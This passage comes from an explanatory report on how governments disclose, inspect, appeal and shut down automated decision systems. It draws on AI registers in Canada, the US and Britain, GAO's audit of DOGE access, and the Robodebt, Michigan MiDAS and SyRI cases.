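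GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both, and GAO lists both as open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed with that recommendation, but as of September 2025 GAO had heard nothing more since receiving a plan in August 2024.

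The department may also be slow to learn from its contracts. In a separate review, officials from the department and three other agencies told GAO that their policies didn't require them to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. Before negotiating with the next AI supplier, a contracting officer could write down what the department asked of Anthropic, what Anthropic offered and where the talks broke down.

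## Telling the public which systems exist and letting outsiders inspect them

People can't ask how often a system makes mistakes if they don't know it exists. Many governments therefore publish a register of their AI systems, which also helps auditors and journalists find systems to examine.

### What a useful entry contains

An entry should state what the system does, who supplied it, which data it uses, how well it did in tests, its risk class and whom to contact. The fictional benefits office could publish either of these entries for the same model.

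| Field | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Uses AI to make the service more efficient | Chooses about 1,000 of 10,000 benefit applications a year for a possible investigation. Staff may not use the scores for anything else |
| Data | Internal data | Application forms, payroll records and past claims |
| Supplier | Various | Our data team built the model. Example Software Ltd maintains it under contract 114 |
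| Tests | 91% accurate | Last year 600 of 1,000 flags were wrong, and we estimate that the model missed 300 cases. Results for each district and group are attached |
| Risk class | Not high-impact, because staff make the decision | High-impact, because a flag can delay a payment. The signed impact assessment is attached |
| Version | In use | Model 3, in use since 1 February |
| Contact | General enquiries | The monitoring owner's direct number, and how to appeal |

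Everything in the bad entry is true except the risk class, including the accuracy figure. But a claimant whose payment is late couldn't tell from it that software had picked out her file, and a journalist wouldn't know which contract to request. The good entry will bring the office some bad press, so the register's rules should specify which error figures to publish. Otherwise, officials will choose the most flattering one.

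### Canada's first federal register

Canada's government published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems at 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all of them. One researcher labelled recurring features in the descriptions, and all four authors then discussed and revised the labels. They grouped the labels into themes: what the software does, how the organisation works around it and how much judgment is left to staff. They didn't measure how consistently different readers would apply the labels, so the figures taken directly from the register's fields are more reliable than the themes.

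The register describes products fairly well. It lists each system's purpose, main users, status and developer, and whether it uses personal information. Departments built 43% of the systems themselves and got 38% from outside suppliers. Microsoft accounts for 46 systems. An auditor could use the developer information to see which departments depend on one company.

The register is much less informative about how people use the systems. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure, and many don't mention that the software can be wrong. About a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which helps to flag high-risk travellers, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether officers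 have to act on it.

Das and colleagues report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but this figure reflects only who operates them. Border officers, for example, are government employees, but their decisions affect travellers. A register should have a separate field for the people a system affects.

Some systems may be missing from the register altogether. There are more than 200 federal organisations, though some may use no AI. An applicant who searches the register by name for Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, won't find it. The department may have left it out, listed it under another name or decided that it isn't AI.

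The study also cites a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment. The 4% figure isn't a compliance rate, because a tool that plays no part in decisions about people may not need an assessment.

Das and colleagues conclude that such registers risk creating only the appearance of accountability. Their evidence shows poor disclosure but not necessarily poor practice, since a department may train its officers well without mentioning it. Even a register with little detail has some value, because without it the researchers could not have compared 409 systems or noticed how many came from Microsoft.

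### Late and incomplete lists in the United States

A presidential order in December 2020 first required US agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026. Its officials told GAO that they couldn't determine why earlier ones had not appeared, because documents were missing and the staff responsible had changed. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agency used no AI or had failed to report it. The agency has agreed to write procedures and make someone responsible for the inventory, but GAO still lists its recommendation to do so as open.

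The public could see less than half of the IRS's inventory of AI uses. GAO found that 65 of the 126 active uses in June 2025 were exempt from public reporting, either because the IRS considered them sensitive or because they were research projects. The IRS also added many uses to its internal list late. In November 2022, for example, it began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it didn't list the tool until June 2025.

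GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development listed, so a reader couldn't tell whether the IRS was using them. After staff cuts in 2025, the team in charge stopped its quality reviews and accepted partial entries rather than have none. That is reasonable for an internal list, because an overseer with a name and a contact can ask for the rest, but a member of the public who asks is less likely to get an answer.

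One entry also concealed a change of purpose. The IRS had developed a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now used it to choose taxpayers for audits based on risk. GAO wanted a separate entry for each use. IRS officials disagreed because all three uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument, because a single entry makes function creep hard to see, and the units deal with different taxpayers, whom a wrong selection may affect differently.

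The IRS left other tools off the list entirely. Its contractor ID.me used AI, including biometric software, to verify taxpayers' identities, but officials said they hadn't known that the company used AI. Criminal investigators had left out several contracted tools that gather online information to build cases. They said the rules on commercial products had been unclear and that an entry might reveal too much to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses.

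The IRS could find more AI systems by searching its contracts, but in May 2025 its procurement office had no plans to do so. Officials warned that a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. Still, the IRS had contract software with an AI search function, which it had listed in its own inventory. An inspector can do the same check at any agency by comparing the register with contracts and invoices, then asking suppliers about the gaps. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations.

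### Britain's transparency records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template with a public collection of completed records, began as a voluntary scheme in November 2021. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. Departments and other bodies had published only about six in the scheme's first two and a half years. The number rose after the government made records mandatory for central departments.

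The requirement probably helped, but officials also had to press departments for records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, says in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that "just because something is agreed in a meeting" doesn't mean teams will submit anything. By 2026 the number of records had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

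The duty to publish is a policy rather than a law, and its force comes from the Treasury's control of funding. A minister explained in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) that before a team gets funds for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. This is a useful time to put pressure on the team, but the team may not keep its commitment, and a tool that needs no new money may escape the check.

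Nobody knows how many tools are missing from the records. The target that Government Digital Service met by the end of 2025 covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and left out their associated public bodies. Its *Working in the open* nevertheless describes the records as giving "a full picture" of central government services. The minister said in February 2026 that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use.

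The Government Digital Service also analysed published records in March 2026 to judge their effect on public understanding and trust. This analysis can show whether the records are clear and complete, but finding out whether they increase trust in the government requires surveying both people who have read them and people who haven't.

### Who can inspect a system

A register entry is the agency's own account of its AI system. To check it, an outsider needs access to the system or its records, which somebody can usually refuse.

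| Inspector | Access needed | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Documents, logs, interviews and demonstrations of the system | The agency, in practice, even if the law gives the auditor a right to the records |
| Regulator | Notice of systems and changes, technical documents, and tests | The agency, by withholding information until the regulator or a court compels it |
| Court | A person with grounds to sue, and the records that bear on the case | The agency can claim secrecy, but a judge decides |
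| Journalist | Interviews, leaked files, or records under freedom of information law | The agency, if a legal exemption applies; the journalist can usually appeal |
| Researcher with a test | A description of the data, and staff to run the test | The agency, unless a law or contract obliges it to help |

An audit office can examine a whole system, including parts that must stay secret, but may visit an agency only once in several years. A regulator can require changes only if it knows about the problem. Britain's data protection regulator couldn't act on the bias in police face matching that nobody had told it about. Courts can order an agency to stop, but only after someone sues, and a person who doesn't know that software flagged her is unlikely to sue.

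Journalists choose their own subjects and can publish quickly, but a records request only produces records that exist. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a request to Britain's defence ministry found no central record of this use, with individual staff left to verify what AI had written. Reporters couldn't learn from the reply how often staff used AI or missed an error, but the lack of a record was itself worth reporting. Where good records exist, as with the Flock search logs, reporters can find misuse that supervisors overlooked.

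When an agency can't release its data, a researcher can send it a test to run. A benefits office, for example, could publish the column headings of its case files and a small set of invented cases. The researcher would write a program that compares how often the system wrongly flags people in different groups, and try it on the invented cases. Staff would read the program to check that it didn't copy anyone's details, run it on the real files and return only totals.

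The researcher has to trust that the office used all the files. The program should also count something already public, such as the year's 1,000 flags, to make cheating harder, and an auditor could watch the run. The office should agree beforehand that the researcher may publish the result whatever it is. Amsterdam's openness to journalists about Smart Check was voluntary, and a city with a worse model might have refused.

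### Six agencies that withheld records

Agencies that don't want to be inspected are the hardest test of an inspector's powers. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined what access DOGE teams had at six US agencies and whether they followed security rules. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that four agencies disclosed access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. GAO couldn't determine whether team members could view or change that information.

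| Agency | Information on DOGE's access | Information on security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial | Limited |
| Department of Education | Partial | Limited |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial | Limited |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial | None |
| Small Business Administration | None | None |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | None | None |

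*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports the reasons the agencies gave. The oceanic agency's general counsel doubted that GAO could audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a congressional committee. The consumer bureau, the securities regulator and the education department cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information, and the consumer bureau also complained of an undue burden. GAO replied that none of this reduced its legal right to the records, that it had routinely obtained similar ones before, and that it must keep them as confidential as the agencies do.

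GAO's reply is convincing. The objection about ranking members is especially weak, because federal law also lets GAO begin an evaluation on its own initiative. A lawsuit might justify care with a few documents, but hardly with proof that someone attended a training course. At least some of the requests also required little work. The education department supplied security rules signed by five of its six team members but didn't answer repeated requests for the sixth signed form.

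GAO could examine much more when agencies did cooperate. It could test individual controls at the Treasury and check the sign-in logs at the labour board. But GAO spent 18 months auditing six agencies and still couldn't establish whether the data had been safe. Congress and the public therefore can't rule out a leak, though this uncertainty isn't evidence that one happened.

Agencies have refused GAO in other cases too. For another review, GAO asked 25 agencies about DOGE staff. MeriTalk reports that nine supplied records and six said they had no such staff, so the other ten did neither. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that GAO's general counsel told employees there had been "some outright denials", sometimes of records that GAO had previously received without trouble.

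GAO can sue for records, but a lawsuit could take longer than the audit. A legislature could instead set a deadline for agencies to answer its auditor and withhold part of an agency's budget until it complies. This would work only if the majority were willing to enforce these rules against a government of its own party.

### Secrecy, gaming, privacy and cost

Police and tax investigators argue that disclosing their tools would help criminals avoid them. This concern can justify a vague public entry, but it doesn't justify hiding a tool from every overseer. IRS investigators had left their tools off an internal agency list. GAO suggested that they describe the tools in general terms on that list and keep a separate, detailed inventory of the sensitive ones. An auditor with the right clearance could then inspect the detailed inventory, and the agency could publish the number of systems on it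 so that outsiders would notice a large increase.

Disclosure could also help people game a system. The British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts this as a reason to withhold information, along with harm to law enforcement or to someone's commercial interests. The concern is strong for details that applicants can exploit. If the benefits office announced that its model ignored jobs lasting less than a month, some people would report a long job as several short ones. But the risk of gaming is a weak reason to withhold the model's purpose and error rates, since they don't tell anyone how to lower a score. Some disclosure may even improve behaviour, because applicants who know that the office checks payroll records have a reason to declare their jobs.

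Suppliers have a weaker claim to commercial secrecy when their products affect people's rights. They may fairly protect their code, but the office can write contracts that require them to disclose test results and let auditors examine the rest in confidence.

Privacy limits what the office can give to researchers, since a case file may reveal an illness or a divorce. Totals are safer, but if a table shows one wrong flag among applicants over 80 in a small village, neighbours may guess who was flagged. The office can combine small groups or leave out any count below ten, but this makes unfairness to those groups harder to detect, so an auditor should see the full table.

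The objection that entries take too much staff time is more serious for small bodies and for agencies that have lost staff, as the IRS had. Suppose a good entry takes the benefits office 20 hours to write and ten hours a year to update. In the first year, that is as much time as six investigations take, but far less than the time taken by the 600 needless investigations the model causes. The same effort would be excessive for a tool that only transcribes meetings, and its entry could give just a name, a purpose and a contact.

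Registers can also save money. Two IRS units had separate tools for finding audit issues in the same tax form. Officials responsible for one tool told GAO that they might have avoided some of the work if they had known about the other sooner.

### A dossier for judges

A register entry has too little detail for a judge to decide whether an agency used a system lawfully. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in an official action. The dossier would document the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and become part of the record that courts examine.

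Caputo would also require an agency to follow a formal procedure, as it does when it amends a regulation, if an update to a system amounts to changing the rule the system applies. Judges would base their deference on whether the agency had audited the system to set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than on the agency's expertise.

Suppose a claimant sues the benefits office because her payment stopped after her application was flagged. Today the judge might see her file and a letter explaining the decision. With a dossier, the judge could also see that six in ten flags were wrong and whether the office had tested for bias. If the office had lowered its threshold to flag 1,500 applications instead of 1,000, the judge could ask whether that was a routine adjustment or a new rule about whom to investigate. Caputo's proposal would need a clear answer to that question, because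 agencies change software far more often than regulations.

The main risk is more paperwork, which Caputo himself blames for much of what is wrong with American government. He cites a revision of one air pollution limit that took three years and drew 700,000 comments. He replies that an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions. If the benefits office spent 200 hours a year on its dossier, the work would take just over a minute per application. An agency that used a system for only 50 decisions a year would spend four hours on each, so it would need a shorter dossier.

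Even when audits are reused, a judge who defers to them can miss an error in the case before her, because a model can pass every test of its average performance and still be wrong about an individual claimant. She should use the audit to decide how far to trust the system in general, then check whether the facts of her case support the decision. An outside auditor also needs to check the dossier before a judge relies on it, because the agency writes it and could leave out a bad result as easily as it can from a register.

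The office may have replaced the model by the time of the hearing, so it should keep a dossier for each version for as long as anyone can challenge a decision that involved that version. The audit trail shows which version each decision involved.

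## Appeals, shutdown and repair after harm

A judge can use a dossier only if someone brings a case, and a benefits claimant can't contest a decision she doesn't know about. The benefits office therefore has to tell her that software selected her file, and do so in a way that is likely to reach her, which a letter to an old address is not.

Someone appealing a decision needs reasons specific to her case. If she is told "Payroll records show that Example Bakery paid you $900 in March, and you declared no wages", she can reply that the bakery employed someone else with the same name. She could not answer a notice that said only "Our system identified a risk". For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the EU AI Act will let people ask what part the system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and what the main elements of the decision were. An answer that described the system but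 left out the payroll evidence would be of little use to her.

An appeal has to go to someone who did not make the decision, can see the evidence and can change the result. An official who is only allowed to check whether colleagues followed the procedure will uphold a wrong decision if they followed it.

Finally, the office should not penalise her while the appeal runs. If it stops her payments in May and hears her appeal in August, she may lose her flat before she wins. Michigan's unemployment agency ordered workers to repay benefits before it had determined whether they had protested or appealed in time (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024). The agency settled the resulting lawsuit for $55 million, and a judge gave final approval in May 2025 (Ferguson, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*,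 2025).

### How Robodebt created false debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the department took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights.

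Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rates were different). Mia earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's income | A$0 | A$800 |
| Correct payment | A$500 | A$150 |
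| Overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,550 |

With the scheme's 10% penalty, the department would demand A$5,005 from someone who had declared everything correctly. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the later Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging effectively assumes stable earnings all year. Averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

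Before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the department's figure wrong. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for six months. These details come from the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

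Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The system averaged the income of those who did not respond. It also averaged the income of people who truthfully confirmed their annual income online without being warned how the department would use it. By 27 January 2017 the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

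### The warnings that officials ignored

An official summary of the Commission's findings, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released, shows how early the warnings began.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The department's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those staff had worked out by hand | Went on developing the scheme |
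| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet and said that no new law was needed |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the legal basis | Withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false explanation |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt | Did not appeal, and kept averaging in other cases |
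| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice reached the same conclusion | Never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a recipient named Masterton had a good case in court | Recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling |

A method that so rarely gives the right amount can't establish what anyone owes. Some of the differences may have been small, though, so the 95% figure doesn't mean that 95% of the debts were imaginary.

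The tribunal ruling was the best chance to stop the scheme early. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, told the department to work out one recipient's debt from actual fortnightly pay records. The department considered itself free to reject his reasoning because not every tribunal member shared it. That would have been a fair position if it had appealed to a higher body, but it corrected individual cases and continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients couldn't cite them.

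The Ombudsman was no more effective. His April 2017 report accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers then quoted it to critics as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 the department persuaded him to drop a section on legality from a second report.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The responsible minister received the opinion five weeks later. On 19 November, 32 months after Carney's ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It then settled a second court case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that the averaged figures could not establish her debt. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

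### What the Commission found and what the government repaid

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had colluded to hide its lack of a legal basis. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion, but it saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

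The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. After the Commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers won a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of about A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved the deal on 23 June 2026 and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that sum appears to be debts the government had no lawful basis to demand.

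Australia's Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to protect compensation payments to robodebt victims (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The payments will be exempt from tax and income tests, and claimants should receive them before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

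The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and plain-language notice on departmental websites. It also recommends that Services Australia not pursue a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it, and that it bring significant tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. An inspector can check whether the recommendation on tribunal rulings is being followed by asking which rulings reached senior officials in the past year and what changed as a result.

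### Simple arithmetic, without machine learning

Robodebt used no machine learning, only simple software that divided one number by another under rules written by people. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that it was "not technically an AI system". It would also fall outside the US federal memorandum's definition of AI, so a law that covers only AI could miss a similar system.

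The lesson also applies to learned models because the method of calculation was only part of the failure. The department treated weak evidence as proof and silence as an admission in its dealings with hundreds of thousands of people. A learned fraud score could do the same damage and would be harder to challenge. Anyone with Mia's payslips and a calculator could have shown that her debt was false, but she couldn't recalculate a score from a model she had never seen.

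### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system automatically accused unemployed people of fraud and fined them. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the system's conclusions (Bridge Michigan (2024)). Government Technology reports that penalties could reach four times the sum in dispute and that the state's unemployment agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

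Michigan's system flagged 53,633 cases. When the state reviewed 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 20,965, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017)). The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed about half of these and overturned 47.5% of the findings it reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. The lower reversal rate suggests that staff caught some errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed.

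Compensation reached few of those accused. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement that more than 3,000 people can share, according to Pitt Law PC's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. The agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected (MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024)). One reason for the difference is a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court. According to Legal News, it limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded people whose money was taken earlier, even if they had been falsely accused.

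### What a low appeal rate hides

The right to appeal is an adequate safeguard in an automated system only if most people who don't appeal have no complaint. Officials often defend these systems by pointing out that anyone can appeal. This defense has some merit, because appeals let officials focus on the cases people care about, and the person concerned often knows facts the office lacks.

When people appealed unemployment fraud findings in Michigan, only 8% of the findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The state's unemployment agency later reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70% (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)). People who appealed may have had somewhat stronger cases,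 but the agency also couldn't justify most of the penalties that went unappealed. State auditors had found that poor notice prevented people from appealing in time.

If the fictional benefits office copied Michigan and let its model stop payments without an investigation, all 1,000 flagged applicants would lose their money, 600 of them wrongly. We assume in the table that 5% of those people appeal and that nine in ten of them win.

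| | Wrongly stopped | Rightly stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Decisions overturned | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Payments still stopped | 573 | 400 | 973 |

Sixty percent of the decisions were wrong, and appeals corrected fewer than one in 20 of the mistakes. Yet the head of the office could truthfully report that only 4% of people appealed and that reviewers overturned only 2.7% of decisions. If a new letter left out the telephone number and appeals dropped to 20, the figures would look better while more people went without money they were owed.

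The share of appeals that succeed is a better warning sign. Here it is 27 of 40, or 68%, which is reason to doubt the other 960 decisions. To estimate how many of those are wrong, the office could reinvestigate 100 at random. It should find about 59 mistakes, and the true error rate among the 960 would plausibly be between 50% and 68%. The work would take 500 hours, at five hours per case.

The office can afford to keep paying people while they appeal. If the benefit is $1,000 a month and an appeal takes three months, paying the 13 people who lose would cost $39,000, some of which the office could recover. Continued payment might attract hopeless appeals, and 200 of them would cost $600,000. The office should limit that cost by deciding appeals in two weeks instead of three months, not by cutting off people whose appeals will probably succeed.

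Appeals are still necessary because testing will not cover every unusual case, but they are inadequate as the main protection against an error that a system repeats. The Royal Commission's summary concludes that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure as large as Robodebt.

### A court that did not wait for victims

The Australian government could avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt of the person who sued. Dutch campaigners avoided this problem by challenging the law behind System Risk Indication (SyRI). The law let public bodies combine records on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to identify residents who might be committing fraud. Authorities had used SyRI in several poorer neighbourhoods.

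On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, so nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated. The law also gave people no general right to know that SyRI had processed their data. The campaigners did not have to show that the system had wrongly flagged anyone. The government did not appeal.

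Such a ruling may stop a system that has done more good than harm, but in this case the government chose to withhold the evidence needed to judge that. The judgment is also narrower than some campaigners suggest, since it left lawmakers free to pass a more transparent law. In countries that don't let organisations sue in this way, a regulator or ombudsman needs the power to take a system to court without waiting for a victim.

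### Designing a shutdown

Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot within months because it had planned for that possibility. A system in daily use needs a similar plan that distinguishes a pause from a permanent shutdown. Any manager on duty at the benefits office should be able to pause the model immediately, because the office will miss few cases during a short pause. The official in charge of suspensions should then decide whether to restart the model or withdraw it permanently. Courts and the regulator need their own power to order a stop, because the official may face pressure from superiors.

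Robodebt shows that the office needs a legal trigger in addition to those it already uses for monitoring. If a tribunal rejects the method behind a decision, not just one result, the office should send the ruling to its head and the regulator within a week. It must then either appeal or stop using the method, and it should raise no new debts while the appeal is pending. This rule would have forced a decision about Robodebt in the spring of 2017. The rule could let one mistaken tribunal member interrupt a lawful system, but a higher body can correct the mistake in weeks if it gives such appeals priority.

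While the model is off, the benefits office can go back to having caseworkers choose which files to investigate, provided that enough of them still know how. Sending them a small random share of applications all year, as the office already does for comparison, keeps them in practice. If they can't handle 1,000 investigations, the office should do fewer. Australia's older method covered about 20,000 files a year, while Robodebt planned more than 860,000 reviews in its first phase. No manual process could have replaced Robodebt at that scale, and the department should have treated that as a reason to shrink the programme.

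Before anyone removes the software, the office must preserve the model, its settings, the logs, the letters it sent and the data behind each decision. The supplier's contract should require this, because the supplier has little reason to help once it has lost the office's business. An outside body such as the audit office could hold these records and release them only for corrections, appeals and investigations.

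### Finding and correcting past decisions

Stopping a system does not help the people it has already harmed. Suppose the benefits office discovers on 1 October that model 3, in use since 1 February, has matched payroll records to the wrong people. The model has flagged about 667 applications in those eight months. Staff can list them from the audit trail in minutes, but a one-hour check of each would take the ten investigators about 67 hours apiece, or nearly two working weeks.

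The office should check every case on the list without waiting for people to apply, since most won't. Where the decision was wrong, it should restore the payment, refund any penalty, and notify debt collectors and any other agency that received the false finding. It should also remove the false findings from the training data, or the next model will learn from them.

An agency that has harmed many people must choose between reviewing each case and cancelling every decision of the same kind. Michigan reviewed its cases one by one. The review ended two years after the computer-only findings stopped, and it left in place about 30% of the penalties on people who had not appealed. Australia cancelled all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, which was faster but excused some people who probably owed money. Cancellation is fairer when, as in Australia, the agency never had evidence that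 could prove the debts. Case-by-case review makes more sense when only some decisions depended on the fault and the records show which ones.

### Approvals that expire

An expiry clause ends a law or an approval on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A system's supporters then have to show that it should continue, whereas without the clause its critics would have to persuade a government to stop it. The annual recertification of waivers under the US federal memorandum is a small example.

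Renewal can easily become a formality. The Australian government twice extended Robodebt to later tax years, in budget updates for 2015–16 and 2016–17, without establishing that income averaging was lawful. In the United States, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records, had an expiry date from the start. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, while the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A renewal vote is a weak check if those voting don't know how officials use the power. Congress let the section lapse in March 2020, several years after the phone records collection became public.

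The benefits office's approval to use the AI system could expire every two years. To renew it, the office would have to publish its error rates, the results of a random check of decisions that nobody appealed, and every ruling against its methods. A body outside the office should decide on renewal at least three months before the deadline, so that caseworkers have time to prepare to take over. If they can't, the body will feel obliged to renew the approval even if the evidence is against it.
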